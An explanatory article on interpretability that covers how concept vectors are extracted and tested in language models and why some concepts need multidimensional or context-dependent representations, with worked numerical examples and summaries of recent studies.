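# Concepts that are not single directions: multidimensional, nonlinear and context-dependent representations in language models

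## What a concept vector is and what storing one assumes

A concept vector is a list of numbers that represents a concept, such as "the sea" or "Monday", at one point inside a language model. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, use concept vectors to detect when a concept is present in a model's processing and to change the text the model produces. They can also copy a vector out of the model and store it in a table under a name. Whether the stored vector represents the concept it is named after depends on several assumptions about how models encode concepts, and some concepts violate these assumptions.

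### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting list of numbers. These lists then go through a stack of layers. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A token's 4,096 numbers at a given layer are its activation at that layer. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with 4,096 axes, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

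Each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result to it instead of replacing it, so there is a direct path from the bottom of the network to the top. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers for each token. Recording it once after each layer for a ten-token sentence produces 32 × 10 × 4,096 numbers, or about 1.3 million. A concept vector for this model has 4,096 numbers and belongs to one layer.

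The activation at a token depends only on the text up to and including that token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are identical because the model has processed only "The bar" in both cases, so they cannot distinguish the pub from the piece of metal. The difference can appear only at later tokens. Anyone who collects activations for a concept therefore has to choose token positions as well as a layer.

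### Three ways to get a vector

The simplest method is the difference of means. One collects activations at a single layer from texts that express the concept and from texts that do not, averages each group, and subtracts:

w = (mean of positive activations) − (mean of negative activations)

Suppose a model had two numbers per token instead of 4,096. Three sentences about the sea give the activations (4, 5), (5, 6) and (3, 4), which average to (4, 5). Three sentences about other things give (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average to (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 that points the same way. People often store this unit vector because it records only the direction, leaving the strength as a separate number.

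The subtraction keeps every difference between the two groups, including those unrelated to the concept. If all three sea sentences came from shipping contracts, and the second number tracked formality, then the 4 in (3, 4) would measure formality, and an entry named "sea" would mostly detect legal prose. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this contamination as a general risk of estimating a direction from a finite set of contrasting examples.

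A linear probe is a small classifier that learns a vector w. For an activation h, it computes the dot product h · w by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, then converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until the probabilities agree with the labels. The trained w again has 4,096 entries and can be used as the concept vector. It can differ from the difference of means because training can use any entries that help separate the groups, including those that help only by cancelling out variation unrelated to the concept.

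Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second network, trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, covering four sites in each of the 32 layers with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 entries. In their design, an encoder computes a strength for every entry and keeps only the largest few. A decoder then multiplies each of these strengths by its entry's vector and adds the results. The decoder vectors are the dictionary's atoms, and each is a candidate concept vector. Jørgensen and Hansen prefer them to the encoder's weights because, as with probes, the encoder's weights serve detection and may reflect more than the concept.

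An SAE yields thousands of unlabeled vectors at once. Someone has to look at which texts activate each vector and decide what to call it, and the SAE's dictionary may not contain the concept one wanted.

### Reading, writing and comparing

Reading a concept means taking the dot product of its vector with a new activation. With the sea vector (0.6, 0.8), the three sea sentences score between 5.0 and 7.8 and the others between 1.2 and 1.6. A new activation of (4, 4) scores 5.6, so it counts as being about the sea.

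To steer a model, or write a concept into it, researchers add a multiple of the concept's vector to the activation during a run. The remaining layers then process the changed activation. For example, adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 1) gives (4, 5), the average sea activation.

Patching is a closely related method that takes the amount to add from a real text. The activation (1, 1) scores 1.4 on the sea vector and (4, 4) scores 5.6. Adding 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 1) patches the second score into the first run. The result, (3.52, 4.36), scores 5.6, and its component at right angles to the sea direction is unchanged. If the model's output then changes as the other text would lead one to expect, that is evidence that the later layers use the direction. A good reading score is not evidence of this. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction between whether a representation forms and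 whether the model later uses it in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

The usual way to compare two concepts is to take the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If "harbour" had the vector (0.8, 0.6), its cosine with "sea" would be 0.96. A high value like this is much more informative than a low one, because in 4,096 dimensions two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of only about 1/64, positive or negative. Lee and colleagues note that this has weakened earlier claims that unrelated concepts are at right angles for a meaningful reason.

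*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a vector that detects a concept well also steers a model well towards expressing it. It used 500 concepts in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. It scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept scores above a text without it, where guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model graded the outputs from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

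| Method | Reading (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting, for comparison | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first two methods are nearly tied at reading, but the probe's vector steers less than half as well. The low SAE scores are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues attribute them partly to poor automatic names for the atoms. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to choose and name atoms instead, and got steering scores close to those of a standard light form of finetuning, but still below those of prompting.

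Theory in Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, may explain part of the gap between reading and writing. It gives each concept two vectors, which need not match: a representation vector, which the model adds to the activation when the concept is present, and a probe vector, which recovers the concept's strength by a dot product. Suppose the model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). A happy text with no cat in it has the activation (0.6, 0.8), and reading it with cat's representation vector gives 0.6, a false alarm. Reading with the vector (1, −0.75) instead gives 0 for the happy text and 1 for a happy cat, whose activation is (1.6, 0.8). But this vector would be bad for steering, because adding it is the same as adding about 1.6 units of "cat" and removing about 0.9 units of "happy". So anyone building a table with one vector per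 concept may already have to choose between a vector for reading and a vector for steering.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind all these methods is the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split it into two claims. One is that every concept lies along a single line in activation space. The other is that an activation is a sparse sum of such concepts:

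x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here v₁ is the fixed direction for concept 1, f₁ is how strongly the current text expresses it, and sparse means that nearly all the f's are zero for any given text. Engels and colleagues accept the sum but let some of its terms lie in planes or higher-dimensional subspaces instead of on lines.

The idea goes back to word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in the vectors of an early neural language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same offset separated male words from female ones. This pattern is less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger, more varied one.

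A model that writes about law, cooking and football in dozens of languages presumably has more than 4,096 concepts, but a 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic put forward in 2022, is that models use directions at nearly right angles, of which there are vastly more. Because the angles are not exact, each concept that is present slightly alters the readings of the others. This interference stays small when few concepts are present at a time.

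Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a model needs to store m concepts when at most k are present in any text. If the overlap between any two directions is below ε/k, the leaks into one reading add up to less than ε, and random directions meet that condition once the number of dimensions is of order k² log m. They also prove that linear reading, which means taking a dot product, cannot work with far fewer. With nonlinear reading, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. For a fixed k, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which favours superposition. But doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear reading, and only about doubles those needed for nonlinear reading. A model's activations could therefore be sums of concept vectors and still hold concepts that no dot product recovers cleanly.

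The strong form of the hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, has known counterexamples. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues count 447 papers that mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2025, against 2 in 2022, and find that many assume it to justify a linear method. They propose evaluating the hypothesis only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset. This rule is also sensible for a table of vectors, because each row is in effect a claim of this kind.

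### What a concept store is for

A concept store is a table of concept names and vectors that people keep and govern separately from the model's weights. Similar but smaller collections already exist, such as the library of ready-made steering vectors in *EasyEdit2* (2025).

Storing concept vectors in a table is appealing because ordinary tools work on tables. An auditor can inspect a row and run it against test sentences. If the "sea" vector turns out to detect contracts, someone can correct that row without retraining anything, and version control will show who changed it and when. An organisation can also set permissions so that a monitoring team may read with the "deception" vector but only a few engineers may steer with it.

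Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* that facts in an ordinary model are hard to inspect, check and update because they are spread over billions of parameters. They instead train models to look facts up in an external database. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) describes a related system in which deleting a row removes a factual correction and leaves no trace in the weights. It also warns that changes to such a store are quick to make and easy to hide, and recommends guarding the store as strictly as the weights.

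These arguments carry over to concepts only in part. In a database of facts, the row is the thing the model consults. A row in a concept store is a measurement of something that remains in the weights. Deleting the "sea" row takes away a means of detecting or steering the concept, and the model can write about the sea as well as before. The store is therefore worth exactly as much as the match between its vectors and the model's own encoding, and a table with one vector per row takes four things about that encoding for granted:

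1. The concept has one dimension. A single vector allows a concept to vary only by degree, as formality does. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a circle does not fit on a line.

2. A dot product can read it. This can depend on how one defines the concept. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes for "black" against "white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%.

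3. It sits in one place in the network. A row names one layer, and usually one kind of token position. The concept may instead build up over several layers, appear only at later tokens, as with "bar", or spread over many atoms of an SAE.

4. It stays the same in every context. An average over a hundred prompts looks equally tidy whether or not the prompts agreed with each other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift from one language to another.

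It makes sense to test these in the order given, because each result determines what the next test should measure. For instance, a linear reading may fail only because the concept needs more than one dimension. And to test whether a concept moves between layers or contexts, we first need to know whether its representation is a line, a plane or a curve.

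## Checking whether one direction is enough

A difference of means always produces a vector, even when the model represents the concept as a circle or the two groups of texts have nothing to do with the concept. The vector alone therefore cannot show whether a single direction represents the concept well. Finding out requires checking how well the individual examples agree with their average, whether the vector separates new examples, and how steering with it affects the model.

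### Agreement, separation and steering

The test starts with pairs of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a difference vector for each pair, and the average of these vectors is the difference of means. Changing which texts are paired changes the individual differences but not their average, so careless pairing can make one direction look inadequate for a concept even when it is enough.

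Agreement is the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. Pairing the three sea sentences from the previous section with the three other sentences, in order, gives the differences (3, 4), (3, 6) and (3, 2). Their average is (3, 4), and their cosines with that average are 1, 0.98 and 0.94. The differences (7, 0) and (−1, 8) have the same average but point in quite different directions, and their cosines with it are only 0.6 and 0.72. A concept store would contain the same vector in both cases.

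Small samples exaggerate how well each difference agrees with the average, because each difference is part of that average. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random differences from n pairs have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n with their own average, which is 0.32 for 10 pairs and 0.06 for 250. Comparing the average with differences from pairs that were not used to compute it removes this bias.

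To measure separation, one takes the dot product of the vector with held-out examples and compares the scores of the two groups. A common measure is the discriminability index d′:

d′ = (difference between the two mean scores) / √(average of the two variances)

If both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 and a d′ of 3 to about 0.98.

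One can test a steering vector by adding it to the model's activations on new prompts and recording the change for each prompt, since an average can hide many prompts on which the vector had the opposite of the intended effect.

### Results for 36 behaviours

Joschka Braun made all three measurements in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. He used Meta's 2023 model Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of 1,000 two-choice questions, with each set about one behaviour. In the set on short-sightedness, for example, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun appended the short-sighted answer in one run and the patient answer in another, recorded the layer 13 activation at the answer token in each, and took the difference. For each behaviour, he averaged 250 of these differences into a steering vector and tested it on 500 other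 questions. He measured how much steering changed the difference between the model's logit (its raw score) for the intended answer and its logit for the other answer.

On average the vectors worked, but on about a third of the questions they pushed the model away from the intended answer. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and a random vector would give about 50%. For the six behaviours where steering worked best, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on how Braun wrote the training prompts. Effects of that size multiply the odds of the intended answer by about 8 to 23.

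Behaviours whose differences agreed more had larger effects and fewer reversals. Braun also divided the average length of the differences by the length of their average. This ratio is 1 if the differences are identical, and it grows as they cancel out. It was about 2 for the behaviours that steered best and above 4 for those that steered worst. Since the lengths varied little within a behaviour, the average cosine between each difference and the average difference is roughly the inverse of the ratio, so about 0.5 for the best behaviours and below 0.25 for the worst. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, so a direction can be useful even when individual examples agree with it only loosely.

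How well the vector separated the two groups also predicted how well steering worked. Braun also trained linear classifiers, which separated the groups almost perfectly even for behaviours where steering worked badly, but he fitted and scored them on the same 1,000 activations. A linear classifier can nearly always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels, so this result is weak evidence and the test needs held-out examples.

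Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 across the seven kinds, but no kind steered clearly better than the others, and behaviours that steered badly with one mostly steered badly with the rest. With some of the instruction prompts, the vectors for most behaviours were nearly final after ten pairs, compared with 100 to 150 for the original prompts, but they were no more reliable. One likely reason is that every pair contained the same two instructions, so the differences may have been similar more because of the instructions than because of the behaviour. Similarity between the differences is stronger evidence when the wording varies from pair to pair.

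Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that steering success depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. Part of the variation came from the models' preference for certain answers, such as "A" over "B", so it makes sense to balance the answer letters and check the results for each letter separately.

Braun's results are correlations from one older model and a multiple-choice format. In a shorter version of the work, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) also doubt that the results carry over to methods that transform the activation with a matrix instead of adding a fixed vector. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, cite a study by Bas and Novak in which separation did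 not consistently predict steering. I would therefore use agreement and separation to decide which rows of a table to distrust, but not to replace a steering test.

### Where single directions work

A single direction works well for some concepts. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made a vector for each of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, then subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, to reduce contamination from unrelated features of the stories. Their main findings also held without this last step.

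The vectors detected emotions in prompts that did not name them. They also responded to changes in meaning when only a number in the prompt changed. In "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", the readings shifted as X rose from a safe dose to a dangerous one.

The researchers had the model choose between the activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Readings of the "blissful" vector on an activity had a correlation of 0.71 with its rating, and readings of "hostile" had a correlation of −0.74. To test for a causal effect, the researchers then steered the model with each vector while it processed an activity's name. Steering with "blissful" raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's readings and the ratings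 had itself a correlation of 0.85 with the vector's steering effect.

This is good evidence that the same vectors can be used both to measure emotions and to steer the model, since choosing between activities is very different from writing the stories that the vectors came from. But the steering effects are averages over 32 activities, so we can't tell from them how often a vector shifted the model's preference for an individual activity the wrong way. Emotions may also be an easy case, because they vary in strength, which a single direction can represent.

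Personality traits are another promising case. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a method that automatically turns a written description of a trait into a difference-of-means vector. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait or subtract it to suppress the trait. A later project made two vectors for each of the Big Five personality dimensions, one per pole. If extraversion and introversion were exact opposites inside the model, one of their two vectors would be redundant. Anyone who plans to store one vector and subtract it to get the opposite trait can first extract both and check that their cosine similarity is close to −1.

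### One vector to write and another to read

A one-dimensional concept can still need two vectors, one to write it and one to read it, as "cat" did in the previous section. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that activations are sums of concept vectors, and linear accessibility means that dot products can recover the concepts' strengths. If a₁ is the first concept's write vector and b₁ is its read vector, accessibility requires b₁ · a₁ to be close to 1 and b₁ to be nearly at right angles to every other concept's write vector. The write vectors do not have to be at right angles to one another, and b₁ does not have to point the same way as a₁.

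Suppose two concepts have the write vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The read vector for the first concept has to be (1, −4/3) to ignore the second, because 1 × 0.8 − 4/3 × 0.6 = 0. A text with 2 units of the first concept and 3 of the second has the activation (4.4, 1.8). Reading it with (1, 0) gives 4.4, more than double the true strength, while reading it with (1, −4/3) gives exactly 2. But the cosine between (1, −4/3) and (1, 0) is only 0.6.

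The closer two write vectors are to each other, the larger the angle between the read vector and its own write vector. If the cosine between the two write vectors were 0.96 instead of 0.8, the cosine between the read vector and its write vector would fall to 0.28. The read vector would also be about 3.6 times as long as the write vector, so it would amplify any noise along its direction.

When there are many concepts, a concept's read and write vectors can be almost orthogonal. Garg and colleagues prove this by construction. They take nearly orthogonal unit vectors, one vector c for each concept and two more, p and q, that all concepts share. Each concept's write vector is c + 3p and its read vector is c + 3q. The dot product of these two vectors is about 1, because c · c = 1 and the other terms nearly vanish. The read vector's dot product with any other concept's write vector is about 0,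 so reading works. But a concept's read and write vectors both have length of about √10, so the cosine between them is only about 0.1. The write vectors of any two concepts, even unrelated ones, have a cosine of about 0.9.

This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but it isn't evidence that language models use it. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the vectors have lengths close to 1, each concept's read and write vectors must nearly coincide, so the effect disappears. For a real concept, we can scale the read vector so that its dot product with the write vector is 1. The cosine between them is then 1 divided by the product of their lengths, so a very long read vector is a sign that the two point in very different directions.

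Linear accessibility also requires a minimum number of dimensions. If at most k of m concepts are present at once, reading them linearly takes at least about (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions, ignoring constants. This is close to k² log m, which is enough. The proof of the lower bound uses the dot products between read and write vectors. With too few dimensions, at least one read vector must pick up many other concepts, and when k of these push its score in the same direction, the error becomes too large. Adding a bias and a simple activation function to the probe does not reduce this requirement much.

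The difference of means estimates the write vector if the other concepts are equally common in both groups. A trained probe is closer to a read vector. For example, linear discriminant analysis, one of the classifiers that Braun used, starts from the difference of means and turns it away from directions in which activations vary within each group. A low cosine similarity between a probe and a difference of means may therefore mean only that the row should store both vectors, not that the concept has more than one dimension.

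### Why similar vectors can steer differently

Gao and colleagues explain unreliable steering differently, with what they call the cylindrical representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, concepts are still fixed directions, but the directions of unrelated concepts can overlap.

For a given prompt, the ideal change runs from the model's original representation to its representation of a fluent output that expresses the target concept. This change forms the axis of the cylinder. A stored vector comes from many other prompts, so it usually points partly along this axis and partly sideways. The sideways part may favour the target concept or the concepts that compete with it. Gao and colleagues summarise these sideways directions in a plane at right angles to the axis, and call the parts of the plane that favour the target "sensitive sectors".

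Suppose the axis is (0, 0, 1), and two steering vectors are (0.28, 0, 0.96) and (−0.28, 0, 0.96). Each has a cosine of 0.96 with the axis, and their cosine with each other is 0.84, so they look very similar by the usual measure. If the sensitive sector is on the positive side of the first coordinate, the first vector brings out the concept early, while the second brings it out late or not at all. The sector can also differ from prompt to prompt. We can't work it out from the axis, because a model has more concepts than dimensions and different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis.

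Gao and colleagues tested this on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When they shrank the sideways part of a steering vector, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. This supports the claim that the sideways part matters. They also found that the concept did not appear at similar strengths for prompts with similar axes (correlation −0.034, not statistically significant). This fits the hypothesis, but noisy measurements of those strengths would also give a correlation near zero.

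Braun and Gao disagree about how to interpret unreliable steering. Braun suspects that the behaviours have nonlinear representations, which a constant vector approximates badly. Under Gao's hypothesis, the same failures can happen even when every concept is a straight line. I think poor steering is a reason to test a concept further, but not enough reason to model it with more dimensions.

### Signs that one direction is not enough

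The case against a single direction is stronger when several of these results occur together:

- The differences still agree poorly with the average after 150 or more well-matched pairs. Most of Braun's vectors had nearly settled by then, so more data is unlikely to help. An average cosine below 0.25 is a reasonable warning level, though it comes from one model.
- The two groups overlap on held-out examples, both along the difference of means and along a trained probe, but a nonlinear classifier can separate them.
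- Many prompts move the wrong way when one steers, and this continues with differently worded training prompts.
- The differences disagree in a regular way. For example, they may form two tight clusters that point in different directions, or turn steadily as the concept's value changes.

Regular disagreement is the most informative of these, because noise would not produce it. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday is as long as the step from Thursday to Friday, but it points in a different direction. The seven steps around the circle add up to zero, so using their average to represent "next day" would give a zero vector, even though the concept is perfectly regular.

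## Testing whether a concept needs more than one dimension

The circle of days also shows what a single stored vector would lose. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and Monday sits at (1, 0). If a concept store holds the vector (1, 0) under "day of the week", reading the concept means taking each day's first coordinate:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
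| First coordinate | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same value on the axis, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. Tilting the axis gives all seven days different values, but the closest two are then at most 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 for neighbouring days on the circle, so a little noise would mix them up. The order is also wrong, with Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Using the second coordinate as well removes the problem.

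The vector (1, 0) would still work for a row called "Monday", since Monday has the highest reading. The number of dimensions a row needs therefore depends on whether it stands for one value or the whole family of values.

A test for a multidimensional concept has to check whether its dimensions can be split into separate one-dimensional features, not just count them. For example, the activations for city names might vary in two dimensions because one direction represents latitude and another represents longitude. Two one-dimensional features would be enough to represent that.

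### Reducible and irreducible features

Engels and colleagues define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a point in d-dimensional space to each input in some set. The feature is active on inputs in that set and inactive on all others. For example, the days feature assigns one of seven points in a plane to each token that names a day of the week, and is inactive on "sea".

A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its space splits the coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

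- The feature is separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Knowing a then tells one nothing about b.
- The feature is a mixture: p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b). The symbol δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, so in a share w of cases only a varies. These cases must not overlap with the rest.

Latitude and longitude are the standard example of a separable feature. Every place has both, but if a city's latitude gives no information about its longitude, they are two separate features that occur together. The rotation in the definition matters when the coordinates are correlated, as they are among Italian cities because Italy runs from north-west to south-east. Rotating the axes to run along and across the country removes most of the correlation.

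Dog breeds can form a mixture. A one-hot code gives each breed its own coordinate, which is 1 for that breed and 0 for all others. With four breeds, poodle is (1, 0, 0, 0) and beagle is (0, 1, 0, 0). The code has four dimensions, but a text about a poodle uses only the first. The code therefore splits into four yes-or-no features that never occur together, and each can have its own row.

The circle of days fails both conditions. If the first coordinate is 0.62, the second can take only two values, so the coordinates are not independent, and no rotation makes them independent. No large group of days lies on one line, either.

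These definitions are statistical, so whether a concept counts as multidimensional depends on the texts as well as on the model. The definitions also describe only how the activations are distributed. Showing that the model uses the shape of that distribution requires intervening on the activations.

### Measuring how reducible a feature is

Real activations are noisy and never meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues turn each into a matter of degree. The separability index is the mutual information between a and b, the number of bits that one reveals about the other, at the rotation where it is smallest:

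S(f) = min I(a; b)

For a cloud of points in a plane, the test uses 1,000 angles. At each angle, it sorts the points into a 40 × 40 grid and computes the mutual information from the counts. A minimum near zero across the angles means that the feature is separable. For seven equally likely points on a circle, one for each day of the week, the minimum is 1.95 bits, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify the day.

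The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

The vector v and the number c set the band's direction and position. Its half-width is ε times the typical size of v · f + c, and Engels and colleagues use ε = 0.1. They find the best band by gradient descent, adjusting v and c in small steps that increase the share of points inside it. For the ideal circle of days, no band holds more than two of the seven points, or 29%. For four equally common dog breeds, a band around zero on the poodle axis holds 75% of the points.

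An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Neither index has a natural cut-off, and Engels and colleagues concede that the resulting degree of reducibility may be subjective. The separability index can also mislead when a concept has only a few values. Seven equally common, tight clusters placed arbitrarily in a plane can have an index of up to about 2.52 bits, which is higher than the circle's. A high separability index therefore suggests that the dimensions belong together, but it isn't evidence that the values form a ring.

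### A sum of planes and lines

With these definitions, Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis so that each concept adds a matrix times a short list of numbers to the activation, instead of a number times a vector:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

For the days, f would be (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the day's angle on the circle, and the two columns of V would span the circle's plane. The features must be irreducible, and few of them are active at a time. Their subspaces must also be nearly at right angles, meaning that any unit vector from one feature's subspace has a dot product of at most δ with any unit vector from another's.

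Using more dimensions per feature may greatly reduce the number of features a model can represent. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of k-dimensional features that fit can still grow exponentially with the size of the activation, but in their construction the exponent shrinks with k². Fitting as many planes as lines would then take roughly four times as many dimensions. Their upper limit on the number of features that any arrangement could fit is far higher, so the true maximum is unknown. If it is close to what their construction achieves, training would strongly favor representing each concept in as few dimensions as possible.

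### Searching for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders

Engels and colleagues designed a search that needs no list of concepts and relies on how an SAE represents a circle. Two atoms can reproduce every point on a circle, but nearly every point then requires both. An SAE learns to use few atoms at a time, so given a large dictionary it tends to place many atoms around the circle and use only those near the current point. If ten atoms are evenly spaced, each has a cosine of 0.81 with its neighbours. Atoms on opposite sides have a cosine of −1, but a chain of similar atoms connects them.

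The search has four steps:

1. Group the SAE's atoms into clusters by cosine similarity.
2. Run the SAE on many activations and rebuild each one from a single cluster's atoms, setting all other atoms to zero. Skip activations that use none of the cluster's atoms.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the rebuilt activations. PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Project the points onto the planes of components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5.
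4. Compute both indices in each plane and average them.

Engels and colleagues first tried the clustering on artificial data with two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space. Nearly all the active atoms of a 64-atom SAE lay in one plane or the other, and the clusters recovered both circles almost exactly.

Researchers divided about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected about half of the clusters by hand. Three clusters contained clear circles, which showed the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century, each in order. The circles were clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component mostly measured how strongly the feature was active, so a plane that includes it can miss the circle.

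They then ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by (1 − the mixture index). The cluster for days ranked 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th. Another way of combining the indices ranked days 8th, years 12th and months 105th. The researchers had already found the circles by eye, so the ranking shows only that the indices agree with human judgement on these three cases.

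The SAEs for Mistral 7B had 65,536 atoms and were trained on layers 8, 16 and 24. Clustering the layer 8 atoms gave about 2,700 clusters, and the researchers inspected about 2,000 of them. Only the clusters for days of the week and months were clearly irreducible and easy to interpret.

Engels and colleagues were puzzled to find so few multidimensional features, and they offer four explanations. They may have failed to understand some high-scoring clusters; most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, which a search using planes would miss; the clustering may be too weak; or there may be few such features. In GPT-2, eight clusters ranked above the days-of-the-week cluster, which gives the first explanation some support, although tight clusters with no special arrangement can also score high on the separability index. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that a concept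 fits on a line, and a direct test is better when the concept's values are known.

### Counting dimensions when the values are known

An ordinary linear probe for the year in which a song came out tries to predict the year itself. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the probe choose what to predict. Given a concept's value z and the activation x, it looks for a smooth function f(z) that a dot product can predict well:

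minimise the average of (f(z) − w · x − b)²

The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out constants. The first function is the one the probe predicts best, and each later one is the best that is uncorrelated with those before it. The number of functions the probe can predict on held-out examples estimates how many dimensions the concept occupies. This number would be one if years lay on a straight line (the year itself) and two for days on a circle (the two coordinates).

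Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. Half of each set was used for training and half for testing. In both cases the model used more dimensions than the concept has. A date is a single number, but linear combinations of the five best-predicted functions of the date could approximately pick out each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. A single direction for the year can't isolate a decade such as the 1980s, because its readings keep rising with the year and so can only separate later years from earlier ones.

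Modell recombined the 32 best-predicted functions of place and found that many were large in one state and small elsewhere. Two rows for latitude and longitude would give a place's rough location but leave out much of the information about it that is available in the model.

The method assumes that the concept's value is independent of everything else in the text. If most works from one decade were songs and most from another were films, the method could count a direction for songs as part of the representation of time. Balancing the examples, or repeating the count within songs alone, would guard against this. The count also does not show whether the dimensions are separable, so it complements the two indices.

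### Emotion as a plane, and what the plane leaves out

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. If a model represented emotions using these two dimensions, the representations would lie in a plane without forming a ring.

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) used Google's Gemma 2 27B to repeat part of Sofroniew and colleagues' study of Claude. He used the same emotions with new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and applied PCA to the resulting emotion vectors at layer 31 of 46. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variance and ran from "terrified" to "optimistic". The second accounted for 13.4% and ran from "nostalgic" and "serene" to "playful" and "outraged". The corresponding shares in Claude were about 27% and 14%.

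For 45 of the emotions, Hollowell could compare these components with human ratings. The first component correlated with pleasantness at 0.72, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.67. Each component was nearly uncorrelated with the other rating, so the two measure different things.

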